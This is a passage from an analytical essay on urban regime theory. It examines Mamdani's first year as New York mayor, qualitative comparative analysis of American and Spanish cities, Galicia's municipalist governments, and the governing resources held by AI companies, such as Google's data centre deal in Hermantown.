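He also tried to negotiate a compact like Boston's. Business leaders wanted to see the schools improve before they guaranteed jobs, but school officials wanted firm commitments and more money before they guaranteed improvement, and the talks failed. The two sides reached the bad outcome of the game before any student had to make a decision.

None of the three cities is a full test of Stone's argument, because each had part of what he thought an opportunity agenda would need, but none had all of it for long. Their experience suggests that he was right about the difficulty, but it can't show that a city with everything on his list would succeed.

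### New York under Zohran Mamdani

Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, became mayor of New York in January 2026. He had promised free child care, fast and free buses and a rent freeze, and wanted higher taxes on corporations and high earners. New York State holds much of the money and legal authority he needed, so his first year shows fairly clearly what a mayor with a popular agenda can and can't do alone.

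| Policy | Who held what it needed | What the state did in 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child care | The state had most of the new money, and the city and local providers ran the places | Committed $1.2 billion | About 2,000 free places for two-year-olds are open, and 10,000 more are due in autumn 2027 |
| Free buses | A state-run agency sets the fare, and state lawmakers would have to replace the income | Left them out of the budget | The fare is $3, and the mayor has proposed no source of money |
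| Rent freeze | A city board whose members the mayor appoints | Had no decision to make | The freeze is in force, and a judge has upheld it |
| Taxes on high incomes | The governor and state lawmakers | Refused them, but taxed expensive second homes | The governor has proposed narrower taxes to pay for child care |

Of the promises, the rent freeze came closest to needing only the city's own authority. On 25 June the Rent Guidelines Board voted seven to one to freeze rents on both one-year and two-year leases. According to *It's official* (Burke, 2026), the board had never before frozen two-year leases. The freeze covers rent-stabilised flats whose leases come up for renewal between October 2026 and September 2027. About a million of the city's 2.3 million rental homes are rent-stabilised.

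Mamdani had named six of the board's nine members. According to City & State's *Mamdani's first 100 days*, he got the chance partly because his predecessor, Eric Adams, tried to fill seats just before leaving office and mostly failed. Landlords then sued, arguing that the board had run a sham process to deliver a campaign promise. Judge Brendan Lantry rejected their case on 25 November, although he accepted that the freeze might harm the city's housing industry. *Judge upholds NYC rent freeze, marking win for Mamdani* (Brand, 2026) reported that the landlords' lawyer had not said whether he would appeal.

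Lantry also called the mayor's promises to freeze rents "reckless and irresponsible", because only the board has the power to set them. Frank (2026), in *Judge Who Saved Mamdani's Rent Freeze Rebukes 'Reckless' Campaign Promise*, quotes him adding that elections have consequences and that a mayor may appoint people who share his views. So Mamdani could choose most of the people who set rents, though he couldn't set them himself. Like Santa Monica's rent control, the policy costs the city budget very little. Landlords may respond by spending less on repairs, but the effects wouldn't be visible for some time.

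### Why child care moved faster than buses

Child care needed far more money than the rent freeze, but it came first. On Mamdani's eighth day in office, Governor Kathy Hochul committed $1.2 billion to it, including funding for 2-K, a new programme that gives two-year-olds free places. City & State's *What Mamdani got* (2026) describes the arrangement as good for both of them, because Hochul was running for re-election. Child care seems to have moved faster because Hochul, who had the money, wanted it too.

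Parents needed little persuading to apply. ABC7 New York (2026) reports in *More than 2,000 children receive 2-K offers in New York City* that over 5,700 families applied for just over 2,000 places, which officials valued at an average of $26,000 a year per family. Unlike the students in the game, these parents didn't have to work for years before finding out whether the offer was real.

Child care providers had more reason to doubt the city. In August it still owed money to many early childhood centres, and some owners had taken out personal loans to get their classrooms ready. Mamdani promised to hire 200 more people to process contracts and payments (Gould, 2026, *Mamdani promises to fix NYC's childcare payment mess before 2-K launch*). The 2-K programme opened in September with more than 2,000 children. In October the city announced that it would reach 22 of the 32 school districts the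 following autumn (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026, *Mamdani and Hochul Bring 2-K to All of the Bronx*). Providers that have had to borrow to stay open may hesitate to add classrooms, so late payments could slow the expansion even if the state's money arrives.

An older city programme gives lower-income families vouchers for child care, mostly with state money, and a family of four can earn up to $116,000 and still qualify. In October more than 16,000 families were waiting for a voucher because the programme had run out of money, while some providers were struggling to fill their places. *Mamdani will clear 10,000 families off waitlist for low-cost childcare* (Yi, 2026) reported that the city would take 10,000 families off the list. Parents wanted places and some providers had them, so the obstacle was a shortage of public money rather than either side's doubts about the other.

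The state had clearly committed to 2-K only for the first two years. On 7 December Hochul proposed a fund that would provide more money from 2028. She would raise the corporate tax rate by one percentage point for businesses with more than $10 million in taxable income, and reduce the tax write-offs of certain business owners who earn over $2 million a year. Wuthmann (2026), in *Hochul says she'll raise taxes on New York businesses and the wealthy*, put the yield at over $3 billion a year. The fund was still only a proposal, but it addressed the programme's main weakness, which was that providers deciding whether to build a classroom could not be sure that someone would pay for it in year three.

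The proposal was also a change of position for Hochul. In the spring the state legislature had backed higher taxes on high earners and large corporations, and she had refused. Mamdani tried to pressure her by warning that he would otherwise have to raise the city's property tax to fill a $5.4 billion budget gap. The city council would not agree, and he dropped the idea in May.

The state did help him in other ways. It approved a tax on second homes worth more than $1 million, which Mamdani said would raise $500 million a year, although the city's comptroller doubted it. It also agreed to let the city spread its pension contributions over a longer period, which would free an estimated $2.3 billion over two years if the city's pension fund boards accepted it. City & State counted these as wins, and they helped balance the budget. But the city still can't raise taxes on high incomes itself,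 so Mamdani will have to ask the state again whenever he needs that money.

Free buses had no comparable ally in Albany, the state capital. Hochul opposed them, as did Janno Lieber, who chairs the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), the state-run agency that operates the buses. Some local politicians wanted to help low-income riders first. The MTA expected about $850 million from bus and paratransit riders in 2027, and investors in many of its bonds are relying on fare income. Even if its leaders had supported free buses, the MTA would have needed someone to replace that money and reassure its lenders.

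In July the city and state did agree to speed up buses on at least 50 busy routes, the part of "fast and free" that doesn't require giving up fare revenue. ABC7 New York's *NYC bus riders could save minutes on every trip* (2026) put the saving at up to six minutes a ride.

On 7 December the city's Economic Development Corporation, which the mayor controls, estimated that free buses would save riders $873 million a year. *Mamdani renews his push for free buses* (Nessen, 2026) notes that the corporation also claimed the savings could support 3,900 jobs but gave no evidence. The $873 million consists of fares that riders would stop paying, so the MTA would lose roughly what they saved, and the figure isn't a net gain for the city. There may still be a good case for the policy, but it would have to rest on who gains and on benefits such as faster boarding.

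Some riders have already stopped paying. Paid bus trips fell by nearly 8 per cent in June compared with a year earlier, and the MTA's bus fare income fell by $31 million in the first half of 2026. In *Mamdani hasn't made NYC's buses free. Riders stopped paying anyway*, Nessen (2026) reports Lieber's suggestion that talk of free buses was partly responsible. Lieber had an interest in saying so, and the figures can't separate this from other causes. But the subway and commuter railways brought in more fares over the same period, so a general drop in travel is an unlikely explanation. If he was right, a campaign promise changed people's behaviour without any of the money needed to keep it.

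### Is this an opportunity regime?

Mamdani's agenda overlaps with Stone's fourth type in a few places. Stone's list included better transport and education, and 2-K provides education at a very early age. Free child care may also allow parents to take or keep jobs. Mamdani's agenda depends on money from outside the city, as Stone thought an opportunity agenda probably would.

Its main aim, however, is to make the city cheaper to live in, which helps poor residents but also many others. By the city's own count, only 36 per cent of bus riders earn less than $50,000 a year, and the city intends eventually to offer free child care to everyone. The rent freeze fits the progressive type better.

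Jobs have been a smaller part of Mamdani's agenda. After his first hundred days, City & State observed that, unlike earlier mayors, he hadn't focused on economic development, although the city had lost 20,000 jobs in 2025. He has since tried to use the Economic Development Corporation to advance his agenda, but none of his main promises guarantees work or training to people who grew up poor.

The agenda also requires much less of residents than Stone's fourth type would. Parents fill in an application, tenants renew a lease and riders get on a bus. None of them has to spend years preparing for a job that might not exist. New York could carry out all of Mamdani's promises without building that kind of mass involvement, which is one reason an affordability agenda may be a better place for a city to start. The children who entered 2-K in September 2026 will finish school in about 2042, and someone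 will need to have arranged jobs for them by then.

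## What comparisons of cities show about ambition and resources

New York's buses still charge a fare because the state held the money needed to make them free. One city's experience can't establish that a governing agenda needs resources to match its ambition, so researchers have to compare cities where agendas succeeded with cities where they didn't.

Ordinary statistics don't suit comparisons of governing coalitions very well, because detailed studies of them are fairly few and one resource may be useless without another. Several political scientists have therefore turned to qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method that the American sociologist Charles Ragin developed in the 1980s for comparing a moderate number of cases.

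### How QCA works

The researcher first decides whether each city has the outcome of interest and whether it has each condition that might explain that outcome. Here is an invented example with six cities.

| City | Organised residents | Council majority | Regional allies | Carried out its agenda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
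| D | Yes | No | No | No |
| E | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | No | Yes | No | No |

Organised residents are necessary in this comparison, because every city that carried out its agenda had them, but they aren't sufficient, because D had them and still failed. Neither of the other conditions is necessary, since B succeeded without a majority and A without allies. But every successful city had either a majority or allies, so those two can replace each other.

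Real cases are rarely so tidy, so researchers also report two scores. Consistency is the share of cities with a given combination that succeeded. Coverage is the share of successful cities that had the combination. In the example, organised residents plus a majority has a consistency of 100 per cent but a coverage of 67 per cent, because city B succeeded another way.

Fuzzy-set QCA replaces yes and no with scores from 0 to 1. Researchers turn raw figures into scores in a step called calibration. For example, a party might score 0 with a fifth of the council seats, 0.5 with two fifths and 1 with a majority. A condition is necessary if no city scores higher on the outcome than on the condition, and sufficient if no city scores higher on the condition than on the outcome. The cut-offs are partly a matter of judgement, and moving one can change the result.

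Stone's matching rule states a necessary condition for success. He wrote that a viable coalition "must" be able to mobilise resources that match its agenda, not that every coalition with such resources will succeed. Only a coalition that succeeded without them would therefore refute the rule. His list of what each type of regime requires is a bolder claim, because it makes every item necessary.

### Fourteen American cities

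Kilburn (2004), in *Explaining U.S. Urban Regimes*, applied QCA to other researchers' published case studies of 14 American cities to examine why some had a progressive regime and others had a development or caretaker one. Two of the four conditions in the analysis described the local market: the strength of the city's finances and how easily local capital could move elsewhere. The other two described local democracy: how much residents took part in civic life and whether they elected councillors by district or citywide.

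None of the four conditions was necessary or sufficient for a progressive regime. Three combinations of market and democratic conditions explained the progressive cities.

Sound finances and civic participation are close to things Stone thought a progressive agenda needs, yet neither turned out to be indispensable. This weakens his list less than it seems to. Capital mobility affects how hard a city can bargain, and ward elections affect who sits on its council, but they aren't resources in his sense because nobody brings them to a coalition. General civic participation also isn't quite what he meant. A city where few people go to meetings may still have a couple of hundred who will fight for one planning rule for fifteen years, as San Francisco did.

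Another limit is the small number of cities. Four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways, so 14 cities must leave at least two combinations unobserved, and probably more. The coding also relies on the original case studies, whose authors may not have agreed on what makes a city progressive. Finally, Kilburn set out to explain which kind of regime emerged, so the study leaves open how much of its agenda each regime carried out.

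Wang (2018), in *The Extent of Policy Integration and the Formation of Urban Regimes*, more harshly criticizes studies like Kilburn's for describing correlations and missing the process by which partners come together. He is right, but correlations can still be evidence against a claim that a resource is necessary. If Stone thought every progressive regime needs a certain resource, one well-documented progressive regime without it would show that he was wrong.

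### Eighteen Spanish cities

Spain's 2015 city elections produced something closer to an experiment, because new governments with broadly similar aims took office in many cities in the same year. They were formed by citizens' platforms that grew out of the 2011 protests by the Indignados against austerity and political corruption. According to CORDIS, the European Union's service for publishing research results, the platforms unseated established parties in 18 cities with more than 20,000 inhabitants, including Madrid and Barcelona. At the next elections, in 2019, only the governments of Barcelona and Cádiz kept power.

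Adrian Bua, a political scientist at the Autonomous University of Barcelona, compared all 18 and published the results in the journal *Urban Studies* in 2026. His summary for CORDIS names six conditions:

- capital mobility
- the city's fiscal capacity
- civic capacity
- the coalition's position on the council
- allies in higher levels of government
- city size

He measured them with European and Spanish official statistics, interviewed experts to help interpret the findings, and used fuzzy-set QCA.

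Civic capacity was necessary for a progressive regime to establish itself, but no single condition was sufficient. Smaller cities could make up for weak support from higher levels of government if the coalition was strong on the council and the city had money. Allies at those higher levels mattered more in larger cities. Capital mobility made less difference than Bua had expected from the literature. He thought this was probably because Spain shares tax revenue between levels of government, which reduces the damage if investors leave for political reasons.

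The finding about civic capacity is weaker support than it appears for Stone's view that progressive agendas need involved citizens, because it depends heavily on how Bua measured success. *The Politics of Urban Regime Contention*, an earlier conference version of the study by Bua and Ryan, uses electoral consolidation as a proxy for regime change. Organised residents vote and persuade their neighbours to vote, so civic capacity would help a coalition to win again even if the coalition had governed badly and achieved nothing. One would therefore expect roughly the same result whether or not progressive agendas need involved citizens to carry them out.

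All 18 coalitions also came out of social movements. Such a coalition depends on organised supporters from the start, whereas a progressive mayor with a strong party or a rich labour union might not. This may partly explain why civic capacity was necessary in Spain, while civic participation was not necessary in Kilburn's American cities.

With so few clear successes, the conditions they share could also be due to luck. If six unrelated conditions were each present in nine of 18 cities, and only two cities succeeded, the chance that those two shared at least one condition by accident would be about 80 per cent. Fuzzy scores reduce the problem because they count partial successes, and Bua had reasons to expect civic capacity to matter before he looked. Still, the split between smaller and larger cities must rest on quite few cases.

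### Winning city hall in Galicia

Two of the 18 cities show more directly what a new government can lack. A Coruña, a port of about 250,000 people, and Santiago de Compostela, the regional capital with 96,000, are in Galicia in north-western Spain. Socialist mayors had run both cities for most of the time since Spain returned to democracy. Bua (2025), in *Dans et contre l'État*, describes each city's old arrangement as a development regime in Stone's sense, built around property developers and their lenders. Firms with city contracts for services such as water and waste joined later.

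In May 2015 platforms called Marea Atlántica and Compostela Aberta formed minority governments in the two cities. They wanted more public housing, a municipal basic income, an audit of the city's debts and the return of privatised services to public control. Several people told Bua that the manifestos had put ambition ahead of practical detail. This makes the two cities unusually good cases for studying the matching rule, because the platforms chose their goals during a burst of public enthusiasm and then had to look for the means.

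Bua drew on 31 interviews from early 2021 and nearly 300 newspaper articles. The table lists the main things the new governments needed and what happened when they tried to get them.

| What the platforms needed | Who held it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Votes on the council | The established parties | Rivals on the left and right joined forces to block proposals, including at budget time |
| Routine administrative work | City officials | Missing information and late objections held up policies |
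| A way to reach residents | Neighbourhood associations | They offered to help in return for a privileged role, and the platforms turned them down |
| Fair news coverage | Local and regional media | The media attacked the new governments, which had cut their advertising income |
| Money for large infrastructure | The regional government | It withdrew or delayed funding, including for a new station in Santiago |
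| Freedom to hire and spend | The national government | A 2013 austerity law restricted both |

Stone's list leaves out several resources or includes them within others. He treated legal authority as a single resource that officials bring. The Galician mayors had formal authority, but to use it they needed the cooperation of staff who feared prosecution after a huge corruption inquiry and who, in many cases, had worked under the Socialists for decades. Santiago nearly lost its bus service because officials announced, a few days before the city was due to award a new contract, that it hadn't met the consultation requirements.

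The neighbourhood associations differ because their help was available. One member told Bua that one of their Facebook posts had reached 3,000 local people in four hours, which the city government could never do. The associations expected to keep their traditional role as go-betweens. The platforms preferred to consult residents directly, through participatory budgets and similar schemes, so they lost the associations as a partner without gaining enough active citizens to replace them.

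*New Municipalism in Galicia and the problem of the state* (Bua and Davies, 2022) found that the platforms were better at blocking old policies than at putting new ones in place. A Coruña halted the privatisation of its port, and Santiago stopped the transfer of a large water treatment plant to an environmentally valuable site, though it also introduced a municipal basic income. San Francisco's limit on offices was a similar victory to the two blocked projects.

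More basic problems hurt both city governments with voters. In Santiago the local press reported so much on potholes that people called it the battle of the potholes, and in A Coruña people complained about dirty streets and a stalled building industry. A lawyer whom Santiago hired in 2016 to clear the backlog compared the city to a broken-down car that the councillors kept loading with luggage, such as the basic income, when they should have been repairing the engine. Neither city could safely neglect the routine services at the bottom of Stone's scale while pursuing a progressive agenda. This fits his ordering, although he only spelled out what a progressive agenda needs beyond a development agenda.

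Both cities support the matching rule. Each government attempted a great deal with few resources, carried out little of it and lost office after one term. The evidence is slanted, because many of the interviewees were on the losing side and explaining a defeat. Bua and Davies also clearly wanted the platforms to succeed, but they report plenty of the platforms' mistakes.

Opponents also made the shortage worse. Parties and contractors took the new governments to court, and some cases against councillors came up just before the 2019 election and collapsed after it. People with a stake in the old arrangement were using their resources to stop others from acting, which is much closer to the "power over" that Stone found less useful.

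Bua found that capital mobility mattered little in Spain, but business may still have mattered a lot. A measure of mobility captures only the threat to leave. A builder who depends on local planning decisions, or a firm with a contract to run the city's water, can't easily leave, so it stays and fights.

### Can a coalition lose an election and still govern?

The platforms failed to gain what Bua and Davies, in *Understanding the crisis of New Municipalism in Spain* (2022), call "regime incumbency", the degree to which a coalition has built up the capacity to deliver its agenda across government, the economy and civil society. Winning or losing an election doesn't automatically give a coalition this capacity or take it away. The old regimes in both cities had become weak enough to lose elections, but Bua and Davies argue that they kept considerable power to constrain the winners, which helped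 the old regimes return to office in 2019.

The idea counts against measuring regime change by re-election, including in Bua's own later study. Re-election can miss changes that outlast the people who made them, such as San Francisco's office limit, which has survived decades of mayors who would never have proposed it. It can also suggest change where there has been little, since a popular mayor may win again because the opposition is divided.

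Barcelona, one of the two cities where the 2015 government survived, shows that a single yes-or-no score can hide uneven results. Ada Colau was mayor for two terms, until 2023, and governed through what *Remaking Public Politics?* describes as a novel alliance with civil society. The Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung, a German left-wing foundation, sees lasting changes from those years in planning, housing and feminist policies, but much less change in security. Scoring each policy separately would show this difference.

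The four-year term is a further difficulty, because a regime is supposed to last. Bertolin (2023) notes that European researchers have often kept Stone's rule about resources while overlooking the requirement of long cooperation. He thinks this looser usage was needed to make the theory work outside America, and he may be right. But the Spanish comparison can only identify coalitions that were re-elected once, and it is early to call those regimes.

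### National money and bargaining position

Bua's explanation for the weak effect of capital mobility resembles an earlier argument by Kantor, Savitch and Haddock (1997), whose *The Political-Economy of Urban Regimes* compared eight cities in Western Europe and the United States from the 1970s onwards. They argued that a city bargains with business in an environment made up of its local democracy, its market position, and its links with other levels of government. This environment influences who joins the governing coalition, how the public and private sides coordinate, and what they try to do about economic development.

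National support can strengthen a city's bargaining position with local businesses without increasing its total budget. Suppose two cities each spend €100 million a year. One raises €80 million from local businesses, while the other raises €30 million and gets the rest from the national government. If businesses that pay a tenth of the local tax threaten to leave, the first city risks losing €8 million and the second €3 million. The second city's mayor can therefore refuse more of their demands.

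Two of the same researchers, Savitch and Kantor, later compared ten cities in *Cities in the International Marketplace* and concluded that the cities have real choices under global competition. Lambelet objects that they use "resources" to mean background features that strengthen a city's bargaining position, whereas Stone meant things that partners bring and exchange. He is right that these are different, but money from the national government is often both, because it makes a mayor less afraid of investors and can pay for the housing they won't build.

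This view of cities creates a problem for Stone's argument that the agenda determines which partners are needed. If a city's circumstances shape both its agenda and its coalition, the two will tend to match even if a mismatch never brought a coalition down. A city with generous national funding, for example, might adopt bold plans and attract capable partners because of that funding. Cases like the Galician ones are valuable partly because a sudden political wave raised ambitions while circumstances stayed mostly the same.

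### Several routes to the same agenda

Bua found that council strength and fiscal capacity can compensate for missing allies, and Kilburn found three different combinations behind progressive regimes. Both results suggest that resources can replace one another. This is consistent with the matching rule but harder to reconcile with Stone's single scale of difficulty.

The formal version of the rule gave each agenda one fixed list of required resources. If resources can replace each other, each agenda has several possible lists, and a coalition has to complete only one. One agenda is then clearly harder than another only if every list for the first includes everything on at least one list for the second.

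Some pairs of agendas can be ranked by difficulty and others can't. A hotel district needs legal authority and either a bank's money or a national grant, while a limit on offices needs legal authority and a majority of voters. Neither is harder in general, because one city may have loyal voters but no bank, and another a bank but uninterested voters. Affordable housing that developers pay for is harder than both, because it needs authority, money and voters.

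Stone's scale is therefore a rough guide to agendas that build on one another, but not a ranking of everything a city might want to do. It also doesn't show which missing resource will make an agenda fail. In a small Spanish city, an agenda could apparently go ahead despite hostile regional politicians if the council and the budget were sound. Such politicians were a bigger problem in a large city, perhaps because large cities have more projects that need permission or money from higher levels of government.

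One resource can replace another only within limits. If any resource could replace any other, the rule would mean only that a successful coalition had enough of some resource, and no city could be evidence against it.

### How to avoid a circular test

The rule also can't be tested if a researcher judges a coalition's resources by its results, for instance by taking the defeat of Santiago's coalition as proof that its activists weren't enough.

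A better test would set the requirements before anyone knows the outcome. At the start of a term, one researcher could estimate the laws, council votes, money, land and trained staff that each of the coalition's main promises needs, using budgets for similar projects elsewhere to get rough amounts. The same researcher would record what each partner has and what it has publicly agreed to supply. Four or eight years later, a second researcher who hasn't seen those estimates would score what the city delivered, counting homes finished, contracts signed and rules in force. If coalitions that looked badly short of resources at the start delivered about as much as the rest, that would be evidence against the matching rule.

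Parts of such an inventory already exist. A researcher can look up most of Lambelet's five resources in a land register, zoning plan, budget or vote count. De Socio used shared directors to measure business communities, a method that doesn't depend on whether any policy worked. Bua's official statistics on city finances have the same advantage. The inventory should also include what the city itself owns, such as airports and transit systems, because Imbroscio criticized regime theorists for taking the split between government and business for granted.

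Sager (2010), in *Institutional preconditions for the collective capacity to act in urban areas*, used QCA on 17 European cases and measured a city's capacity to act by how well it coordinated policy, in both process and outcome. That was reasonable for his purpose, which was to find out which institutions make cities capable. But using the same measure to explain cities' success would be partly circular, because it already includes outcomes.

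Resource holders' willingness to contribute is the hardest thing to record in advance. New York's mayor needed state money for both child care and free buses, but a list of who controlled which resources would not have shown that the governor wanted only child care. Public statements and signed agreements can provide some evidence of willingness beforehand, though resource holders can bluff or change their minds.

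### Do the types explain anything?

In *Explaining urban regimes*, the political scientist Keith Dowding (2001) argues more generally that extending the idea of a regime to several types made it more descriptive and less explanatory. He considers *Regime Politics* the high point of this research because Stone had a specific puzzle to solve, namely why politicians with quite different voters behind them kept forming similar governing coalitions. Stone's answer was that they all needed the capacity to act.

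If a researcher calls Burlington's regime progressive because of its housing policy, the label can't then explain that policy. Wang adds that the types are separate categories with no common dimensions for comparing them. He lists more than a dozen attempts to classify regimes since the 1980s, and the continuing attempts probably mean that researchers haven't found what causes the differences.

Dowding wanted to break the types down, rather than discard them, and look at the factors that explain collective action in general, meaning why people contribute to a shared goal when each could leave the work to others. The best reply is that Stone's scheme already does some of this. In *Urban Regime Theory in Comparative Perspective* (1994), Gerry Stoker and Karen Mossberger had argued that regime theory's main contribution is to draw attention to collective-action problems, which vary with the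 purpose, make-up and position of the possible partners. They then proposed a new typology of organic, instrumental and symbolic regimes.

Stone's more ambitious regime types face different problems of this kind. Development requires a few large organisations to commit, progressive rules need citizens who keep paying attention, and an opportunity regime needs students and employers to trust each other. These differences lead to predictions that aren't part of the definitions. Development regimes should be vulnerable to losing a single big partner, and progressive regimes to supporters slowly losing interest. The departure of the downtown banks and the later decline of Chicago's industrial policy fit these predictions reasonably well, though nobody has tested them across a large set of cities.

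The reply works only if researchers use the types in this way, and Dowding's approach can sometimes explain more than any label does. Wang notes that by 2005 Stone had come to think that shared purpose does more than selective incentives to hold a coalition together. The Galician platforms had a strong shared purpose and deliberately gave up most of the incentives. They capped politicians' pay, at first left city appointments unchanged, and cut the advertising that had kept newspapers friendly. Within four years, the activists complained that the councillors ignored them, and the councillors felt that the activists had left them to face the attacks alone.

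## Which governing resources AI systems and their owners hold now

Those who withheld resources from the new governments in A Coruña and Santiago were all people or organisations run by people, as were those who held resources in Atlanta, New Haven and New York. Stone had no reason to consider any other kind of holder in 1993, but his matching rule would also apply if AI systems, or the companies that own them, came to hold the resources a city needs.

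### Who is in control when a city uses AI?

People who say that AI "controls" something may mean one of three different things. The AI may be only a tool, as when a planner in a department that issues building permits asks a chatbot to compare an applicant's drawings with the building code, reads the answer and then makes a decision. The chatbot makes expertise easier to get, but the planner still supplies it, and the department would only be slower without the chatbot.

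Now suppose the department has let its experienced staff go, and only one company's software can process its applications. The company can double its price or drop the product. It now holds a resource the city needs, much like a bank the city can't replace. People still decide whether to supply that resource, but they work for the company.

The AI system itself holds the resource only if it decides whether to grant each permit and nobody can reverse its decisions in practice. Officials may be unable to reverse them even if they have the legal right. If the system decides 10,000 applications a year and three officials can each recheck 200, they can review 6 per cent. That might be enough if they can tell which decisions look wrong and can switch the system off, but it would be very little if they can do neither.

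An AI system doesn't hold a governing resource just because it influences officials. Mayors have always had persuasive advisers, and a mayor who can ignore the advice still makes the decision. The distinction is less clear when an official approves every recommendation without reading it, because the official could say no but never does.

### Google's money and Hermantown's land

Investment money is the resource that AI companies most clearly hold, and a long dispute in Hermantown, a small Minnesota city just outside Duluth, shows how a city can bargain over it. In 2025 Hermantown was considering a $650 million data centre, the largest development in its history. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Hermantown kept public in dark over data center proposal* (2025) reports that officials would not name the company behind it, saying only that it was American and in the Fortune 50.

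In *What's with all the secret data center agreements?* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, notes that developers and local officials often negotiate in private under non-disclosure agreements. This secrecy helps to keep the public out of development deals, because residents can hardly organise against a company whose name they don't know.

Hermantown residents petitioned for a further environmental review, and in November 2025 a developer paused the data centre project. But its backers kept securing property and power. In January one of the developers bought several homes on a nearby road for between $1.5 million and $2.7 million each, according to the radio station KAXE (2026). The regional electricity company then announced an agreement to supply the data centre with power, and the customer turned out to be Google.

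Google still needed the city's legal authority over land use, and it also wanted a tax break. Under the terms proposed in the City of Hermantown's *Hermantown Data Center Tax Abatement* (2026), Google could recover up to 85 per cent of the new city taxes on the project, to a maximum of $80 million. It would invest at least $650 million in each of up to three phases, and the first phase would employ at least 40 people.

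The city's other slides, *Development Agreement & Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026), emphasised that Google would fund a $130 million infrastructure project and pay $40 million for schools over 28 years and $4.5 million for the city over 20 years. This was a fairly ordinary development deal, in which a city gives up future taxes to get a large investment. But MPR News' *Hermantown tables vote on key agreements for contentious Google data center* (2026) reports that the council put off its decision after hours of public testimony on 4 May.

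In October Google dropped its request for the tax break. Wicklund (2026) wrote on the city's behalf, in *City Responds to Google Announcement Regarding Tax Abatement Agreement*, that the city was pleased the company had heard the community. Google also cut the project from four buildings to three, limited their height to 33 feet and agreed to monitor private wells nearby. The deal includes a $210 million agreement to cover decommissioning if Google abandons the site.

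The council approved the project unanimously on 30 October. Protesters had chanted for two hours to stop an earlier meeting, and the city limited attendance at the final one to 85 people. MPR News' *Hermantown approves controversial Google Data Center during late night meeting* (2026) quotes a resident telling the council, "You've changed as little as possible to legally say that you listened." Three lawsuits are pending.

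The concessions were worth more than he acknowledged. The city now expects about $3 million a year in property tax from the project. Under the spring terms, Google could have recovered up to roughly $2.5 million of that. Residents seem to have won this money by delaying the project, since Google's side had already bought land and arranged power that would be of little use to it elsewhere. But they didn't stop the data centre, which most speakers at the final meeting opposed outright.

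The decommissioning agreement is harder to value because promises like Google's appear to be untested. Several of the officials and others whom the Federation of American Scientists interviewed for *A Guide to Better Data Center Policy for Local Governments* (2026) knew of no data centre that had ever closed.

Other places have found that they can bargain. Saline Township in Michigan granted a data-centre developer only about a ninth of the $147 million tax break it wanted (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). In November the Minneapolis council narrowly voted to require its own approval for each new data centre. According to *Minneapolis City Council approves new data center limits and regulations* (MPR News, 2026), this was the second choice of members and residents who had wanted a ban. Speakers at a National League of Cities meeting recommended zoning changes and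 enforceable operating agreements as ways to get more out of developers (Lawrence, 2026, *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say*).

In all these places, people decided whether to invest and whether to allow the investment. Google holds governing resources in the same sense as Yale or the Swiss railway, and the bargaining is no different because its buildings will run AI. If anything, Google may want less from city government than the downtown bankers once did, because a data centre mainly needs land, power and permits.

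### Expertise gets cheaper, but someone has to use it

Cities already use AI to do some of planners' work. In April 2025, California's governor announced that Los Angeles would get AI software from Archistar to help people rebuild after the January fires. The software checks house plans against zoning and building codes so that applicants can fix mistakes before they submit the plans. City and county officials still issue the permits.

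Easier access to expertise could matter more to groups that never had much of it. A tenants' group with no member like David Jones, who exposed flaws in the Chamber of Commerce's study in San Francisco, can now ask a chatbot to look for missing costs in a developer's figures. The group still needs someone who can tell whether the answer is right, but that takes less skill than doing the analysis. If progressive regimes need the middle class largely for its skills, as Stone thought, AI should make them somewhat less dependent on it, although nobody seems to have tested this.

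Developers can use the same tools, and they often start with more experience. Even officials who had worked with data centres for years told the Federation of American Scientists that they had only learned in the previous six months about community benefit agreements, contracts in which a developer promises a place particular benefits in return for support or approval. A chatbot could have explained these agreements in a minute, but only if an official had known to ask about them.

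A city that stops hiring planners because software does the work could eventually depend on whoever sells the software. Los Angeles is far from that point, since its officials could go back to checking every plan by hand. The risk is probably greater in small cities, where the planning department can lose most of its expertise when one person retires.

### Could automation shrink a city's budget?

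Governments will still have tax revenue whatever happens to AI, but they might have less of it, depending largely on what they tax. Philadelphia relies heavily on a wage tax, whereas Hermantown will benefit from the data centre mainly through property tax. With at least $650 million of investment and as few as 40 jobs in the first phase, the project could involve about $16 million of investment per job.

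If AI replaced many workers, a city that taxes wages could lose much of its revenue. Consider an invented city that collects $60 million a year from a tax on wages and $40 million from property. If total wages fell by a third, the city would lose $20 million a year. To replace that, it would need nearly seven data centres that each pay as much as Hermantown expects from Google.

This is the pessimistic version. Displaced workers may find other jobs, AI may make some city services cheaper, and new profits may raise property values. But profits often go to shareholders who live elsewhere. A national or state government can tax some of those profits wherever they end up, while a city usually can't. Cities would therefore most likely depend more on other governments, as Mamdani already does for child care. That could still benefit a city if the outside money left its mayor freer to refuse local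 businesses, as Kantor, Savitch and Haddock argued.

All of this reasoning is about a future loss of wages and isn't evidence that any city has already lost revenue because of AI. The Hermantown figures are real, but they show only that a data centre can pay a lot of tax while employing few people.

### Legal authority stays with people, at least on paper

Some American states have barred legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. A legal person, such as a corporation, can own property, sign contracts and sue in its own name. Without that status, an AI system can't own the land under a data centre or be a party to a development agreement.

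In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement, hoping it would take corruption out of government contracts. The authority remained his, because the president's decree made him responsible for setting up and running the system. Diella would hold a governing resource in the full sense only if it chose the winning bidders and neither Rama nor the courts could in practice undo its choices.

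An AI system's legal status may matter less than the paperwork it handles. In Santiago, a late objection from officials who had no authority to decide what buses the city should have nearly left the city without a bus service. An AI system that handled a city's consultations, deadlines and records could delay policies in the same way, and laws on personhood wouldn't prevent it. The city would need staff who could spot a mistaken objection and carry on without the system.

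For now, humans make the most important decisions about AI projects. Elected councillors in Hermantown approved the data centre, and judges will hear the lawsuits against it.

### Can AI supply public support?

Stone thought organised public support was the hardest resource to build, so it would matter a great deal if AI could produce it or take it away. The best evidence is on the narrower question of whether AI can change people's opinions.

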